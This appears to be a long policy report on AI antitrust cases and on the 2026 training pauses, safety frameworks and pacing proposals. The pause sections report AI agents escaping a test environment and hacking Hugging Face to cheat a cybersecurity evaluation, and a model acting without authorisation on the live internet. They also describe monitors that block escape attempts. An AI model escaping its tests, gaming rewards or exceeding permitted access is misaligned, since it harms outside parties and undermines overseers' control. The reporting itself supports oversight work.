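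Tying goes further, because the customer must take a second product to get the first. Tying is hard to judge with AI because a regulator has to decide whether an assistant is a separate product or just an improvement to the old one. These cases can also take years. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, complained to the European Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft had tied its rival product, Teams, to Office. Microsoft's commitments to sell the two separately became binding in September 2025.

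A firm that adds an assistant to a package can raise the package's price and earn AI revenue from people who never use AI. A firm that owns a popular platform can also keep rival assistants off it or charge them for access. A search company can also write AI answers from the web pages it already copies for its index. A publisher loses little by blocking a start-up's crawler, but blocking Google's could remove it from search results, a risk few publishers can take.

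Speed matters because regulators usually step in after a launch. If an assistant gains 10% more users every month, its user base will have about doubled by the time an order arrives eight months later, and grown to about 16 times its original size if the order takes 29 months. By then, users have formed habits and saved their conversations, and some rivals may have given up. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, warned that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*.

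### Microsoft's missing third option

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging it misled about 2.7 million customers. This is a consumer-law case, so the ACCC does not have to prove that Microsoft tied Copilot to Office or harmed a competitor.

Microsoft raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159, and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, two emails and a blog post gave subscribers the impression that they had to pay more or cancel. Microsoft also had "Classic" plans, which kept the old features at the old price without Copilot, but subscribers learned of these plans only after starting to cancel.

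Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post did not mention the Classic plans. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), Microsoft argues that customers subscribe to get new features, and that Classic was a temporary offer to keep people who were leaving. It adds that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a blog post in January 2025 did describe the Classic option. The price increases were also the first in about a decade, apart from currency adjustments.

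Maddocks, an Australian law firm, expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments. That seems right, because a good reason for adding Copilot does not explain why the company left out the cheaper plan. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds soon after the ACCC sued. The court had not given judgment by late July 2026.

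If all 2.7 million customers renewed an annual plan once at the higher price, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra. Some would have chosen Copilot anyway, so the gain from any deception is smaller. Australian courts can fine a company up to three times its benefit from a breach, or A$50 million if that is more. A fine near the maximum would make the alleged conduct unprofitable, but Microsoft collected the money at renewal and would pay any fine years later.

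Britain's competition regulator, which also enforces consumer law, is investigating the same price rise. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the investigation in July 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft extended the change worldwide.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, opened the app's business messaging system to companies of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, and Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity had joined it by April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge the companies behind these assistants for answering users' questions.

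On October 15, 2025, Meta banned general-purpose assistants from the system. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from January 15, 2026, to existing ones. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta let other assistants back in from March 4, 2026, but charged their providers between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country. These dates and prices come from the European Commission's decision, as described in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026).

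At those prices, an assistant's maker would pay between about €15 and €40 a month for a person who received ten replies a day. Few firms could afford that for a user of a free product. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" without publishing a calculation, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order can last until June 2029, unless the main investigation ends sooner. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* notes that the Commission had used such interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. To impose them, the Commission must show an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious,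 irreparable damage, so its findings against Meta are provisional.

Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that the assistants strained its systems and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for, and said it would appeal.

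That complaint has some merit, because the order protects OpenAI as well as small firms such as Luzia. The legal reasoning is also new. EU regulators have usually had to show that a dominant firm's infrastructure is indispensable before forcing the firm to share it. In February 2025, the EU's top court dropped that requirement for platforms built for outsiders to use. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found that only the WhatsApp decision cited the new judgment. The Commission answered that Meta had already chosen to invest in the system and open it. That answer applies to WhatsApp, but the next company to build a popular platform may decide it is safer never to let rivals in.

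Italy acted sooner. Its competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for placing Meta AI in WhatsApp, a practice closer to classic tying. It added the ban to that investigation and imposed interim measures in December, before existing assistants were due to lose access. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* reports 37 million Italian WhatsApp users. The Commission left Italy out of its own charges to avoid duplicating the Italian authority's work.

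### Publishers and Google's AI answers

In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators whose work it uses for AI. The investigation also covers whether Google puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to that material, according to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*.

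Publishers say that people read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting their sites. PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* cites research in which searchers were 34.5% to 54.6% less likely to click on a link when a summary appeared. Such comparisons can exaggerate the harm if Google shows summaries mainly for questions that people could settle without clicking.

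Google replied in December 2025 that the case risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market. On June 3, 2026, it announced that publishers could opt out of AI search without affecting their ranking in ordinary results. The same day, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to offer publishers such a choice. The Commission then asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out, and their answers could decide the case, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

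If one newspaper opts out of Google's summaries, Google can still write a summary from a competitor's article and place it above the newspaper's link. The newspaper then loses many of the same readers, and the summary no longer cites it. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in unless most of the others leave too.

Google continued to expand AI Overviews during the investigation, launching it in France on July 22, 2026, more than seven months after the Commission opened the case. Five French publisher groups complained in October. They have not published any traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The case was still open at the end of October, and fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

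The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid some of this delay by setting rules for the largest platforms in advance. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million under that law for ranking its own services, such as flight and shopping searches, above competing ones. The breach had lasted 28 months, and the decision did not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The fine was 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company.

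Two orders from the previous week may matter more for AI. Google must open Android to rival AI services and share search data with competitors, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that chatbot makers will get daily records for five years at prices based on Google's costs, and that Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data. Unusual queries are valuable to a small rival because it has few users of its own to learn from.

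### Generative AI in the US search case

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The case concerned Google's payments to Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine on their products. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In his ruling on remedies a year later, Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case".

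Google can no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant or Gemini app. A phone maker that installs Gemini can therefore install ChatGPT beside it. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. It can still pay for default placement, but Mehta later limited those contracts to one year. Google does not have to sell Chrome. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

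Mehta included Gemini because Google could repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. A Google executive had testified in April 2025 that the company was already paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. But the court was also more cautious about breaking up Google or banning its payments, because well-funded generative AI companies had become a real threat to it.

### Regulators' delays and the products' growth

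The table compares the time each authority took with how much the product grew. The US row starts when Google opened Bard, now Gemini. The first action in that row is the Justice Department's November 2024 proposal for remedies that covered AI.

| Case | Launch or change | Time to first formal action | Time to binding order | Growth or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Microsoft 365, Australia | October 2024 | 12 months | None by July 2026 | Worldwide home-subscription revenue up 26% in the year to September 2025 |
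| WhatsApp ban, EU except Italy | October 2025 | 7 weeks | 34 weeks, temporary | Meta AI already had 1 billion monthly users in May 2025 |
| WhatsApp ban, Italy | October 2025 | Related case already open | Under 12 weeks, temporary | As above |
| AI Overviews, EU | March 2025, first EU countries | 8 months | None by October 2026 | From 1.5 billion monthly users in April 2025 to over 2 billion in July |
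| Gemini in the search remedies, US | March 2023 | 20 months | 29 months | From launch to 450 million monthly users in July 2025 |

Regulators acted fastest on WhatsApp, where Meta had changed its terms on a known date and the authorities could order it to restore the old ones. No remedy is as simple for AI Overviews, because many people like the summaries and the Commission would have to decide what terms are fair to publishers. Even the quick EU order came after existing assistants had faced seven weeks of the ban and ten weeks of the fee. Meta then offered a month of free access while it negotiated.

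Growth during a case does not prove that the disputed conduct caused the growth. The connection is clearest at Microsoft, where home subscribers rose 7% while revenue rose 26%. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose about 18%, as one would expect from a price rise. Google's AI summaries and Meta's assistant might have grown nearly as fast even if the companies had given publishers and rivals everything they asked for.

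### When one giant challenges another

Fast entry by an established firm can be good for competition. Microsoft's chatbot challenged Google in search, and pressure from Google later led OpenAI to declare an emergency. Few start-ups could have done either. Customers have also gained, since Google offers a capable assistant free and Amazon includes one in Prime. The effect on prices is mixed, however, because Microsoft raised prices for Australian subscribers when it added AI to their plans.

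Comscore's data on US prompts to seven assistants, the best recent market-share figures, support the argument. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell by 20 percentage points, and Gemini gained almost two thirds of that. The combined share of the other five assistants grew from 13% to 20%, so Google's rise did not displace them.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The assistants' total fell sharply, from at least 5,200 in January to at most 3,800 in June, regardless of how the smaller five split their share. But the top two assistants still had 80% of prompts, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

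These figures do not show whether people moved to Gemini because it was better or because it was already on their phones. Researchers could test this by comparing assistant use on similar phones sold with and without Gemini as the default, and the US remedies may make such comparisons easier. Putting an assistant in widely used products does not guarantee that people will adopt it. Microsoft has sold Copilot licences for only about one in fifteen business users of its office software. The figures also count only prompts to assistants, so they reveal little about how AI summaries affect search and publishing.

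The argument is a good reason to let Google and Microsoft launch quickly, but it doesn't justify Meta's ban well. ChatGPT and Copilot were already competing on WhatsApp, and removing them had no obvious benefit for customers.

### Lawsuits as a price on haste

Competition law mostly protects rivals and customers, while liability for harm could slow launches more directly by making a firm pay when its product injures someone. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states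 on rules for the whole industry.

California's November 16 suit also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer. No court has decided whether any of these allegations is true.

A lawsuit affects a launch decision only to the extent that managers expect to lose it. In the earlier break-even example, the limit on added risk was 3 percentage points if the firm bore only its own loss, but 1 point if it also had to pay for the $10 billion of harm to outsiders. If managers see a 20% chance of having to pay that $10 billion five years after the failure, and discount future costs by 10% a year, the possible judgment adds only about $1.2 billion to the expected cost of a failure. The limit is then 2.4 points. Quicker trials or a better chance of proving what caused the harm would bring it closer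 to 1.

Court files can help with that proof because lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Microsoft's admission about its emails is more reliable than a leak, and the WhatsApp decision gives an exact date for each change in Meta's terms. But a complaint contains only what one side says it can prove, and settlements often leave the main dispute undecided. Apple, for example, paid $250 million over Siri without admitting liability.

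If the states suing OpenAI obtain dated test results, launch plans and approvals for particular models, the suits could produce better evidence than is now public on whether the company rushed their release. Those records may stay private if OpenAI settles early.

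## Commitments, laws and pauses: what happened when firms or governments tried to slow down

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause alone, because rivals might carry on. Later that year it paused some training after two safety incidents, then delayed starting its next model. OpenAI also paused part of its training, and the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for twenty days.

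### Rivals as a condition in safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a firm names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and promises to have specific safeguards in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability. Keeping the promise takes little effort until a model reaches that point, but can then take months of work while competitors with looser policies keep selling.

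In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

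The reasoning works best for misuse. If anyone can buy a rival's model that writes attack software on request, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request. The reasoning works less well for accidents, because a second developer with weak control over its agents adds to the risk of something like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, possibly while losing customers to that rival.

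In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the 2023 promise. The company no longer commits to delaying development on its own unless it has a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. In place of the old promise, it agreed to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving safety.

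Significant leads are rare in this industry. On Epoch AI's index, the top model kept its place for an average of 43 days in the period to April 2026. A policy that requires only a clear leader to delay will therefore rarely take effect.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, assessed nine developers in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

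The grades depend a good deal on who gave them. The seven reviewers included several prominent critics of the industry. They worked mostly from public documents because four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. The finding about pauses is easier to defend because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

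After the attack on Hugging Face, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed the "Critical" threshold in its framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in late July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that OpenAI had not confirmed that they had. In August, the company decided that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, might be at that level in cybersecurity. It strengthened the safeguards and released the model in stages, which delayed the launch by weeks at most.

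### Stopping training, internal use or release

A firm can pause training, internal use or release, and each pause protects against something different. Pausing training stops its models from improving for a while. Pausing internal use stops the firm's researchers from using a finished model to write code or run experiments. Pausing release keeps the model from customers, which limits misuse and costs revenue, but the firm can still use the model to build the next one.

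| Slowdown in 2026 | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive to Anthropic, June | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Twenty days | Sales of rivals' existing models |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Part of its training and some internal use | Two weeks for some training; the largest planned runs were still on hold on August 18 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
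| Anthropic, after two summer incidents | Riskier kinds of training on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Other training |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

### The government's June order

The White House had been watching Anthropic's models since April, when the company revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the White House issued a directive that forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended access to comply with export controls.

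OpenAI, the main rival, could not easily take Anthropic's customers. Officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities and asked the company to delay its broad release, so OpenAI split the launch into restricted tiers. Mythos 5 came back first, for a limited group, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

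Chinese developers faced no such order. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that use of their open models on OpenRouter had surged in the preceding weeks. But customers were also trying to cut costs, and Chinese models are cheap, so the order may explain little of the rise.

Investors and executives complained more about how the government intervened than about intervention itself. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish", since buyers may pay less for a company if officials can hold back its best product. A published rule with a fixed waiting period would let firms plan for the delay, unlike an unexplained directive.

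The June order affected finished models, so Anthropic could go on developing new ones. The order is good evidence that a government can stop a release quickly, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a government slows development.

### The training pauses of July and August

OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

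OpenAI began with internal use, stopping its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards.

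OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. This was sensible because a model trained this way can learn to cheat for the reward, and the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI described the pause in detail on August 18, its largest planned runs were still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing.

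Sixteen days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The company had said that no model planned for release took part in the attack, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that did. OpenAI could therefore hold back its riskiest research and still launch its most important product of the year.

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the start of September. One of the two incidents behind it happened at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and removed its cyber safeguards. The company blamed weak operational security and two faults in the model: it kept believing that it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was not, and it was willing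 to do harm to finish a task.

Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most reinforcement learning had since resumed, but some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It hired no outside auditor to approve the restart, but it gave METR access to transcripts and staff to investigate separate incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. METR had eight weeks for that investigation, with the option of more.

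Both companies used their pauses to build controls that should stay in place afterwards. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's monitoring blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports these details and quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

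The incidents are a likelier cause of the pauses than *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published on July 28 and that some people in the industry credited. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the attack, and both companies had security holes to close regardless of the letter. Warnings alone had achieved less. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks.

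### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's six-week delay had no such trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

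Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, besides the delay, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which pushed back some launches. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. The company also promised to wait 14 days before its researchers use a new, more capable model to help develop later ones.

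Anthropic's February policy probably did not require it to delay, because it had no significant lead. OpenAI's best model had roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index two weeks before. Giving up a promise to delay and then choosing to delay both fit Amodei's view that a firm should decide case by case, but this approach requires outsiders to trust the firm's judgement each time.

Some commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted that Anthropic's pause was real after StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement there in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work was costly, and a third expected an employee to expose the pause if it were a sham. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle the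 question by comparing the original training schedule with the new one and checking how the company used its computing power during the pause.

Rivals did not pause. Constantin reported that, the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI responded by proposing limits for every laboratory.

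Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the news of the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence about the delay itself, but it is hard to use it to argue that shareholders will punish any firm that slows down.

### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

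Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Amodei was describing Anthropic's position among its competitors. If its lead is three months, releasing a model six weeks late cuts that lead in half. Lifland was estimating when AI anywhere near the frontier becomes dangerous, which depends on how fast research advances.

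During the delay, Anthropic's staff keep looking for better training methods with help from its existing models, so the run that starts in January will use methods that did not exist in November. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

That loss can be small. Suppose the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does (an invented figure). If the company got it 42 days late, it would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of research. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would lose 21 days. A delay therefore matters more once AI does most of the research, and it would matter far more if the company also stopped its experiments.

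The 14-day wait may achieve more than a six-week delay because it applies to each new model. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research comes about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Lifland generously assumed that the legal wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

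In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. In September, Amodei had written that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

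Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged Anthropic's 14 days equally harshly. The argument supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during every wait.

None of these estimates is independent evidence, because most of them rely on the AI Futures Project's model, whose central assumption, how strongly AI speeds up research, is a guess. METR later estimated, in the autumn, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the change to help from AI. That makes the assumption more plausible but does not establish the number of days.

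### Four slowdowns as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, researchers compare people or firms affected by an outside event with similar ones that were not. The slowdowns of 2026 are poor natural experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, after similar incidents, while the government was restricting both. Every comparable firm was affected by at least some of these events, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart.

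The pauses were also too short to show up in public measures of AI ability. At its recent pace, Epoch AI's index rises about half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six. Both amounts are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so even a pause that stopped all progress would not be visible in the index.

These episodes show that a leading developer can stop part of its training for weeks and still release a major model soon afterwards. It can also sort its work by risk and restart the safer parts first, which gives it options between a full pause and full speed. The government held back two competitors at about the same time, though without clear rules.

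The pauses cannot show that one firm's restraint leads others to slow down, because Anthropic, which paused after OpenAI, was responding to incidents involving its own model. Race models suggest that restraint by one firm slows others only to a limited degree. The pauses also don't show whether a firm could withstand a six-month delay, since customers and investors may tolerate a few weeks but not half a year. There is even less evidence about whether the pauses improved safety. To show that they did, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to publish how often their agents took unauthorised actions on the same tests before and after the pauses.

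A pause would be more informative if a firm announced in advance what it would stop, for how long and what would justify restarting, and let an outside evaluator record how it used its computing power. Anthropic's delay comes closest, but the company announced it after making the decision and has not published the standard the model must meet in January.

### The argument over pacing

More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed the employees' letter within a day or so, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which is less than asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want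 a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that everyone did.

The signers acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from stopping. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing together but each loses by slowing alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording and had talked to the White House about the need for pacing. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* noted that Anthropic also endorsed the letter and pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself.

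In November Amodei outlined a law based on the general idea. Companies would assess risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

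Much would depend on how "significantly" is defined. A firm that makes one large improvement a year would have to wait once, but if it made the same progress in ten small steps, it might never have to wait unless the agency added the steps together. Firms already release models in small steps, and internal versions can change even more often.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly only if talks failed. Their disagreement depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei estimates that US companies are usually at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States can slow down alone by about that much before losing its lead. If making AI safe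 takes many years, as Lifland expects, no domestic rule can provide enough time.

A domestic slowdown might reduce the US lead over China less than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it would slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn from the answers of American models and could steal American methods. Lifland also prefers a cap on the computing power that firms spend on AI research to a rule based on each model's abilities. Waiting periods achieve so little because research continues during them, and a cap would limit that research.

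OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Firms could stay within such a limit while doing more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at a job without making it better at predicting text. Both companies had just paused this kind of training because it encouraged cheating.

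The White House wants the industry to press ahead. On September 29 President Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI and hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he praised as "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks had already objected to the June restrictions, warning that the country would abandon a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". But the administration has not always followed this approach, since it imposed the year's only mandatory slowdown.

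Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The charge has some merit for licences, audits and resident evaluators, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford more easily than a newcomer can. It applies poorly to the waiting period, which covers only the most capable models and so holds back the leaders, Anthropic among them, while everyone else has time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also noted Amodei's position that complying with a new law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would be more likely to ask for immunity.

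### The antitrust suit

Companies whose leaders publicly support a joint slowdown can face legal risk. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first call for pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

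US law treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products much like an agreement to fix prices, since customers get less for their money either way. But the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives who separately say they favour the same policy have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the law generally lets competitors lobby together for a government rule. The suit looks weak if it relies on public statements alone, though private messages between the companies could change that.

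Under antitrust law, the safest way for a firm to slow down is to do so alone, which is also the least effective. Anthropic can delay its own model without consulting anyone, but agreeing with OpenAI to delay together would invite an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every firm would avoid the problem, because firms could comply without making an agreement with their rivals.

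### Which rules affect speed

Most of the rules that governments have adopted require firms to disclose more. Few of them make a firm wait.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September; "morally binding" | Four layers of controls and auditing | None required |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | Indirect |
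| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Indirect |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Indirect |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation for all; risk assessment and safeguards for the most capable | Some work before release |
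| Bills in Congress | Proposals only | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Direct |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord. Basu reported that it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". A firm could comply without delaying any launch. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

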